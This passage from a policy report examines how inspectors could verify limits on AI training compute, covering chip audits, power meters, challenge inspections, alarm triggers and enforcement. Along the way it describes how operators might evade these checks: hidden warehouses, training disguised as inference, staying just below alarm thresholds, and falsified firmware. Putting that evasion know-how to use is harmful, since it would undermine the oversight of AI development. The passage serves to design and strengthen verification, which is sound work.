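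**Maintenance records.** Repair tickets normally give the machine's position, so a ticket for a rack position that isn't on the plan would be good evidence of undeclared hardware. So would an order for spare parts that fit no declared chip. The total number of failures is less useful. If 100,000 chips produce 2,000 faults in a quarter, 110,000 should produce about 2,200, but an older batch of chips could easily cause the same increase. Wasil and colleagues warn that operators may falsify logs, so inspectors should compare the tickets with what the manufacturer received.

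**Staff interviews.** Technicians may know about buildings that aren't in any document. Inspectors can choose names at random from the site's entry records and ask each person separately which buildings they have worked in over the past year. If the operator uses a separate crew at an undeclared warehouse, staff at the declared site may have nothing to report.

The operator in the example could deceive the verifier in three main ways, and the steps differ in which of them they could expose:

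| Step | 10,000 extra chips on site | Forbidden run described as inference | 20,000 chips in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor plan | If they are in a hidden room | No | No |
| Racks | If they are in extra racks, or inspectors open overfilled ones | No | No |
| Serial numbers | Yes, with random rack positions | No | Only if the chips are on the site's list |
| Links | If they are in an undeclared annexe | No | Only through a dedicated cable |
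| Seals, cameras and meters | If they are running | Possibly, from later power readings | No |
| Maintenance records | If tickets mention them | Possibly, if tickets name the job that failed | If parts or technicians went there |
| Interviews | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

A baseline visit is therefore much better at checking hardware than at checking what the hardware does. Inspectors would need activity logs from the chips or reruns of sampled work to test the operator's account of its training.

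### Inspectors who stay

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, they watched every truck that left the gate, looking for banned missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. START I also provided for permanent monitoring at sites where mobile missiles were assembled. Any vehicle or container big enough to hold one had to leave through a single monitored exit.

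Chips, unlike missiles, are small enough to smuggle out in a car. Inspectors at the gate who examined only large containers would miss an employee who removed a few chips at a time, and searching every bag would heavily burden a working data centre. Permanent monitoring makes more sense at the few plants that package AI chips, where the chip ledger starts.

The best reason to keep inspectors on site at a data centre is to watch the daily repairs that break seals. A small resident team could reseal each server as soon as the technicians finished. It could also start a short-notice inspection without first flying in and alerting the operator.

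New START dropped permanent monitoring. Wasil and colleagues suggest that this was because of its cost and because the two sides trusted each other more by then. Monitors who live at a site also worry counter-intelligence services. START I let a country reject a proposed permanent monitor for any reason, but a visiting inspector only on grounds such as a criminal conviction or an earlier expulsion, because visitors stayed for less time and moved around less.

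### Showing the number and hiding the rest

New START let inspectors choose a missile and count its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads to hide their appearance, as long as inspectors could still count them. An operator could similarly hide a rack's cooling and wiring behind a screen with openings that show how many servers the rack holds and the label on each.

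The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this kind of arrangement managed access. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state can remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It can have inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way. A data centre would need a different rule on computers, because an inspection would achieve little if the operator could log off the machines that inspectors came to check.

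Inspectors also bring equipment that could record more than it should. START I listed the tools inspectors could bring and set procedures for the host to examine them. For chip inspections, the verifier could supply two identical serial-number readers and let the operator pick one at random to take apart, leaving the other for the inspectors to use. A verifier that hid a transmitter in either reader would risk having it found. The reader the inspectors used would stay on site after the visit so that it couldn't carry recorded data out.

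The reader could compare the serial number with the encrypted declaration and display only "listed" or "not listed". Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present or absent. Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot when combined. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility among a million (2^20 is 1,048,576), so the two sides should agree before the visit on the questions and how often inspectors can repeat them.

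Inspectors should also keep interviews to an agreed list of questions that don't expose trade secrets. A technician could answer "Have you installed AI chips in any other building this year?" without revealing anything about a model, but "What is this hall training?" would invite the disclosure of trade secrets. If an inspector hears something suspicious, the agreement should let the team leader request a question that isn't on the list and record the operator's answer or refusal.

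### What a developer can't cover up

An inspection has to expose some information. To work out the size of the largest possible training run, inspectors need to know how many chips each hall holds and which halls are connected. A rival could use the same facts to estimate how large the developer's next model might be and when it could be ready. Even if screens hide the cluster, its cables and cooling pipes reveal part of its layout, because their number and thickness depend on the equipment they serve.

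Customer data is easier to protect. Inspectors don't need to read anyone's prompts, and the operator can replace customers' names with codes in the logs. But inspectors would still see how much inference each code accounts for. If one code accounts for 30% of the site's inference, somebody who follows the industry could probably guess the customer, and would then know how much computing it buys and whether its business is growing.

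The visits could also help a thief or saboteur. After a baseline inspection, the team knows where the guards stand, which cables matter most and which employees have access to the servers that store the weights. Few developers would want a foreign government to know this. The risk would be lower if inspectors could see a detailed plan only on site and take away only their conclusions, though they would still remember much of what they saw.

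Secrets could also leak through former inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who has seen inside several companies would be attractive to their rivals. An agreement could impose a waiting period before inspectors join a developer, but they would probably have to be paid during that time. Using technicians for the counting could save some money, since only the review of code and logs requires rare skills.

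Concerns about commercial secrecy can prevent a verification system from being adopted. The United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. In their other study, they suggest that AI inspectors could get enough access to confirm that no unauthorised training is taking place without seeing exactly what the chips are doing. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible at a large site.

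### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives and has no right to refuse. The executive council of the organisation that runs the inspections can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997.

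The voting rule already favours inspection, so it can't explain this. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states don't invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. An accuser may also have to reveal how it got its information, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. If the suspect is itself a great power, as it would be in a dispute over American or Chinese data centres, smaller states have even more reason not to request an inspection.

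The Convention's timetable would also be too slow for inspecting chips. The state can take up to 108 hours after the team lands before giving access inside the site. The hidden warehouse could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 35 of those hours, and the operator could then delete the evidence from the machines. Removing 2,500 servers and 28 megawatts' worth of power and cooling equipment would be harder, particularly if inspectors watched the exits from the start. The Convention already requires monitoring of vehicles that leave during this period.

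In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed a way to start inspections without an accuser. Their design has three layers:

1. A global network continuously monitors electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with data that companies volunteer.
2. Inspectors visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or a state's request.
3. Certain anomalies in computing automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

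The proposal came out of a two-day research event and leaves open how to set the triggers. Setting them is the hardest part, because every measurement produces false alarms. If each of the example site's twenty power meters raised one false alarm every 90 days, fifty similar sites would produce about 4,000 a year. The IAEA carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, so inspecting a site after every alarm would require an organisation of at least similar size, and almost all its visits would be to honest operators.

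A trigger based on the quarterly compute balance would be more manageable. If the alarm level were set at two standard errors, each honest site would exceed it in about 2% of quarters, so the fifty sites would cause about four unnecessary inspections a year. But the example site's 10 million unexplained chip-hours wouldn't set off the trigger unless the verifier could measure inference more precisely.

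Operators that knew the alarm level could also keep a hidden run just below it. But if the verifier kept the level secret, governments might suspect it of setting stricter levels for some countries. An operator could deliberately trigger alarms with harmless activity until inspectors stopped taking them seriously, and a rival could force an inspection of a competitor by tampering with its meter. For these reasons, the verifier should also visit some sites at random. This would catch some operators that stayed below the alarm level, and nobody outside the verifier would know which visits had followed an alarm.

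Automatic triggers would help less with undeclared sites, which have no meters. The proposed network might detect the warehouse's electricity use, but a 28-megawatt load could also be a factory or a bitcoin mine. Sending inspectors into every such building would be impractical, and governments would object to automatic searches of private property on such weak evidence. Triggers also wouldn't solve the problem that Russia's suspension exposed, which is that a government can turn inspectors away, whether a rival requested the visit or a computer triggered it.

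A more limited version could still be worthwhile. After an alarm at a declared site, the operator could have a short time to explain it, and inspectors could enter automatically if they had received no satisfactory explanation by then. For an undeclared building, the verifier's staff could request an inspection based on several kinds of evidence, and it would go ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council voted against it. No state would have to make an accusation, but people would still judge the evidence before inspectors entered a building that might have nothing to do with AI.

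## Weighing the evidence and acting on it

Before inspectors enter a building or one government accuses another of cheating, somebody has to judge how strong the evidence is. An alarm is stronger evidence of cheating if honest sites rarely trigger one. The simulated power detector makes 288 checks a day, so at a 1% false-alarm rate it would produce about three alarms a day at an honest site. Such a site would get through a whole day without an alarm only 5.5% of the time (0.99^288). The fact that a site had an alarm today is therefore almost no evidence of cheating, because nearly every honest site would have had one too.

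The number of alarms is more useful. The detector flagged 27% of the records from the best-disguised training runs, which would be about 78 alarms a day at 288 checks a day. But a disguise that works on one check will often work on the others, so 288 checks with one meter provide much less evidence than 288 independent checks would.

### Combining two signals

Suppose a verifier oversees 1,000 sites and 10 of them hide a forbidden run. Once a quarter it applies a check, such as the compute balance, that flags 80% of violators and 5% of honest sites. It then adds a second check, based on power readings, with the same error rates.

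| Evidence against a site | Violators | Honest sites | Chance that the site is in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one particular check | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Fails both, with independent errors | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Fails both, with a shared cause of error | 6.4 | 21 | 24% |

The second row shows why verifiers want several kinds of evidence. Two mediocre checks together make a fairly strong case if they go wrong for unrelated reasons.

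In the third row, 2% of the honest sites process large batches of questions overnight. This gives their power use a rhythm like training's and distorts the utilisation figure in the compute balance, so these sites fail both checks. Each check still flags 5% of honest sites overall, so a verifier that tested the checks separately would not notice the problem. It would have to test both checks together on the same sites to discover that most of its double alarms were false.

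Weaknesses shared by both checks also help violators escape. If the verifier investigates every site that fails either check, a violator escapes only when both checks miss it. This happens 4% of the time if the checks' errors are independent. But if both checks rely on the same firmware and the operator has falsified it, the second check adds nothing.

Signals that look independent may not be, especially when the operator designs its own chips. Location pings, snapshots of model weights and chip temperature readings look like three signals, but all of them depend on keys and firmware that the operator created. A verifier should therefore count how many separate things the operator would have to falsify. The utility's power bill, the manufacturer's delivery records and the customers' invoices are better evidence because they come from three organisations, unless one government controls all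 three.

Evading one check can make an operator more likely to be caught by another. Baker and colleagues note that an operator needs people to defeat technical checks: researchers to find a weakness in the chip, technicians to tamper with it, or factory staff to swap in an altered design. An interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told them that many people at the company would normally learn of a design change, because it needs several approvals. Each extra accomplice is a potential whistleblower. The forbidden run itself may also need hundreds of people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. These numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, which would weaken any verification scheme that relies on insiders to report violations.

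### Three overall designs

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the links between chips, sensors such as power meters combined with reruns of declared work, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, with the others as backups. The last three could start with little preparation. The first three could probably be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems.

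They are especially doubtful about security features in the chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reports that in 2024 people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Some flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid that expense, but precise measurement could require one per chip. The example site would then need 100,000 devices, or 3,125 if the verifier accepted larger errors and put one on each rack.

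Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a harder scenario, in which training across small sites loses little efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty must also cover. They judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

Their scheme relies on a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The operator's equipment produces hashes of the data and code it processes. Later, the operator loads the originals into the neutral data centre, which confirms that they match the hashes, runs the verifier's secret tests and releases only the results. The hashes could come from confidential computing, which some chips already support, or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think that focused work could produce and install such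 devices in as little as several months. They say full-scale verification would need at least a year of preparation, and perhaps a few years.

Scher and Thiergart plan for a state that would spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. Where the technology isn't ready, they would rely on physical access instead. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras within a year, while secure remote location checks are at least two years away.

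One of their proposals needs no access to the operator's code. Inspectors would divide the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything outside. The operator could still use a pod to answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. At the rate assumed in the compute balance, 128 of the example site's chips would generate about 64,000 tokens, or roughly 0.26 megabytes, a second. Limiting each pod's outside link to 2.6 megabytes a second would leave plenty of room for prompts as well. But training the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example across several pods would require each pod to send 800 gigabytes of corrections at every exchange, which would take more than three and a half days at that limit.

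This would make a large run across pods impractical, and it would reveal nothing about the operator's models. It would also restrict some permitted work, since images and video need far more bandwidth than text. It does less to enforce a strict limit, because a single pod could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days without communicating with any other pod.

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
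|---|---|---|---|
| What they want to catch | Work that takes thousands of chips for months | Forbidden work at small sites too, including secret government work | Large training runs by a determined state, even if spread over many sites |
| What could start first | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Confidential computing on newer chips, and checks that rely on staff | Inspections, cameras and a chip register |
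| When the rest could be ready | No date; it depends on research | Within a few years | Simple versions in months and robust ones in a few years, if a government makes them a priority |
| How far to rely on insiders | Three of the six layers | As a parallel check, not as the main support of an agreement | Likely to be effective for many kinds of claim |

The disagreement about insiders matters most in the near term, because checks that rely on people are among the few that a verifier could start quickly. Harack and colleagues worry that these checks are unreliable and create security risks. Baker and colleagues share some of this doubt but still count the checks as full layers of verification. The cautious view seems better suited to a small, hidden training run with loyal staff, while the more hopeful view seems better suited to a project with a thousand employees.

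All three reports conclude that verification is probably achievable with enough political will, but their judgements are not independent. Aaron Scher is also an author of the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, as is Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the report by Baker and colleagues. None of the three teams has tested a complete system.

For a developer that designs its own chips, confidential computing is the least convincing starting point, because the operator would supply the hardware used to verify its own claims. Physical access, bandwidth limits and network devices that both sides have examined would all suit such a site better, but they require the operator to let outsiders much further into its buildings.

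### Access that reassures and exposes

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley, who recounts the dispute in War on the Rocks (August 2026), a website on defence and foreign policy, argues that both numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

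The gap between three and seven inspections could still have made a difference. Suppose instruments detected 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and 10 of them were secret tests. Three random inspections would have had a 50% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have had an 81% chance. For a single secret test, the chances would have been 6% and 14%. Whether seven inspections were enough depended on how many tests a violator would need. The similar question for AI is how large a forbidden training run has to be before it matters.

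The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use the same conflict to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. The problem is worst when satellites can't show whether the rival is complying and the same building houses both permitted and forbidden work. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked and foreign powers would use that knowledge against him.

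Vaynman and another researcher, Tristan Volpe, compare missiles with biological weapons. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and is hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. An AI data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but its purpose is as hard to determine as a fermenter's. The facts that inspectors need could also show a rival how quickly the inspected country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work.

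One reply is to narrow the measurement. Daley proposes that monitoring separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected side be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. The neutral data centre is an attempt to do this. But Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether this separation would hold against a hostile state.

Narrow answers protect some secrets better than others. If the example site's monitoring equipment sends out one "yes" or "no" a week, it releases 52 bits a year. A 1-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the weights this way. But a few bits can be enough to show when a developer starts a large run, or that its latest run failed. A rival could combine them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use, and could store everything until it had better AI to analyse it. Daley expects progress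 in AI to make the trade-off harder, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden run is also better at extracting secrets from a permitted one.

The operator could also protect secrets by committing to its records now and revealing them months later, when they are less valuable. Harack and colleagues note that operators would generally prefer long delays and verifiers short ones. Over a 90-day delay, the example site's unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a run above the EU threshold. Delay may be acceptable for code and training data, but the verifier needs chip counts and meter readings promptly.

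Secrecy also matters less if the other side already has the information. If American intelligence has worked out the size of a Chinese data centre, inspectors who count its chips reveal little new, and the same is true of Chinese intelligence and American data centres. Satellite images and public estimates already show a good deal about the largest sites in both countries.

None of this helps if one side doesn't want an agreement. Daley makes a modest proposal that the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping what either could build. Each would get some warning of the other's training runs but lose some of its ability to surprise the other. A country that expected even a short lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to accept.

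### From anomaly to response

Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence, from a simple question to a partial penalty. The table applies a similar sequence to the 10 million unexplained chip-hours at the example site. It divides responsibilities so that the people who collect the evidence don't also decide the punishment, though other divisions are possible.

| Step | At the example site | Who decides |
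|---|---|---|
| Query | The operator gets two days to explain the gap | The verifier's analysts |
| Extra data | It hands over full logs for randomly chosen chips and days, and the verifier reruns more of the declared work | The head of verification |
| Visit | Inspectors check the rows of servers whose records don't fit | The head of verification for declared sites; for other buildings, a governing council can block the visit |
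| Finding | A report concludes that there was a violation, that there was none, or that the question remains open | A technical panel that didn't run the investigation |
| Consequence | A pause, a penalty or sanctions | The governments in the agreement |

Verifiers should query gaps, because most will have mundane explanations, such as a company division that counted reserved chips as busy. Arms control treaties have used standing commissions of experts from both sides to sort out such problems, and a permanent commission can ask awkward questions without causing a diplomatic incident. A 1985 study that Baker and colleagues quote calls this continuing consultation perhaps the most important form of cooperation.

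The verifier can gather more data by taking larger samples, interviewing more staff or assigning more analysts to one part of the site. The IAEA sometimes responds to ambiguous results by having a nuclear facility's entire stock counted again, which is slow and expensive, so operators have a reason to keep good records. If automated tests can't settle the matter, people may have to read the code. Baker and colleagues would have the operator's own employees read it first, since they may already have access, and let the verifier's staff read it only if that isn't enough.

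Refusing inspectors entry has to count as a breach in itself, because otherwise an operator with something to hide would always do better to keep them out. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear safeguards already allow this kind of presumption.

Proving that a declared run took place is much easier than proving that no hidden run did. Harack and colleagues suggest using the limit on a country's total computing power: the more of it the verifier can account for, the smaller any hidden run must be. It would therefore be more useful for the verifier to report a quantity, such as "The operator has not explained 10 million chip-hours, enough for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP", than to report "inconclusive", because governments could then compare the gap with the limit they agreed.

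**Consequence.** In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, stopping the whole example site would cost $4.8 million a day, and stopping only the 5,000 chips on one suspicious meter would cost $240,000 a day. It is difficult to decide who should be able to order a pause, because the accused could veto it if both sides had to approve, and either side could use it to sabotage a competitor if one side could act alone. As a compromise, the head of verification could order a short pause that ends automatically unless the council extends it.

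A pause can also come too late. Under the strict limit of 10^24 FLOP, a forbidden run using the whole site could finish in seven hours, before the two-day deadline for answering the first question.

Governments may also have to act on evidence that never becomes conclusive. Otherwise an operator could get away with a series of small violations, each of them ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or applying it with some probability. For example, an operator that couldn't explain 10 million chip-hours might have to leave the same number unused in the next quarter. An honest operator with poor records would be penalized too, but it would lose less than 5% of its capacity and could avoid the penalty next time by keeping better records.

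For a serious violation, the options include trade sanctions, export controls, an end to shared benefits, and cyber or military attacks. These would hurt everyone, so their main purpose is deterrence. If a state gains G from an undetected violation, loses L when caught, and has a probability p of being caught, it has no reason to cheat as long as

p × L > (1 − p) × G

The loss must be more than four times the gain if p is 20%, but only more than a quarter of the gain if p is 80%, so better verification allows milder penalties. But a government that expects a hidden run to give it a permanent advantage may consider G so large that no credible penalty outweighs it.

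To decide whom to punish, governments also need to know whether a developer acted alone or on its government's orders. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that host governments share the reporting duty they would give cloud companies, so that a government that stayed silent about a violation on its territory would come under suspicion. The host government's duty matters more when developers build and run their own compute, because there is no cloud company to make a report.

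### Who should do the verifying

| Verifier | Main advantage | Main weakness at a developer's own site |
|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | Can hire specialists and start by contract | Usually works for the company it examines and sees what that company provides |
| National regulator | Can demand records and impose fines | May protect its own industry, and can't credibly check its own government |
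| Bilateral body | Each side sends people it trusts | Stops working if either side withdraws, and leaves out other countries |
| International agency | Can apply the same rules to many countries | Takes years to build and depends on its members for intelligence and enforcement |

A private auditor could be useful at an American developer's site, particularly if a regulator chose the auditor and received the report directly. But the audit would do little to reassure China, and Washington would have the same doubts about the auditor of a Chinese state laboratory.

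These bodies could also share the work. In Daley's proposal in War on the Rocks, national laws would oblige developers to keep records that reveal tampering, and a secretariat run jointly by the two countries would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. National regulators would handle most routine contact with companies, and foreign inspectors would check the regulators' work.

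Other countries might accept a US–Chinese body even if they had no seat on it. Baker and colleagues argue that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each has an interest in catching the other. This works for violations that threaten the rival, but not if the two agree to ignore each other's breaches. That risk is a reason to give an international agency at least the right to see the evidence. The agency would still depend on national intelligence for many of its leads, as the IAEA does, since few governments would authorise an international body to spy on them.

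The neutral data centre has to be in some country, and Harack and colleagues warn that a party leaving the agreement might seize whatever is on its territory. If each side hosted one centre, neither could seize all the equipment, but each would have to trust the guards at the centre in its rival's country.

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Office is the regulator that comes closest to having the necessary powers. But neither the AI Act nor the state laws in California and New York require a register of chips and sites, and no international body can demand one from every country.

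The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a small pilot with Anthropic and the privacy software developer OpenMined to evaluate AI safety without exposing either side's confidential data. The pilot tested a model that a developer had volunteered, so it didn't have to establish whether the developer was training another model elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues call for research funding from government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency, along with voluntary trials by companies and contests to break the proposed systems. Even companies that pay outsiders to find hardware vulnerabilities rarely offer more than $100,000, while Scher and Thiergart expect a state to spend billions on evading an agreement. A few million dollars in prizes would be a cheap way to find weaknesses before governments rely on the equipment. Scher and Thiergart recommend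 starting the slowest tasks early, such as building data centres that both sides trust and tracking existing chips, because extra money in a crisis can't make up for all the lost time.
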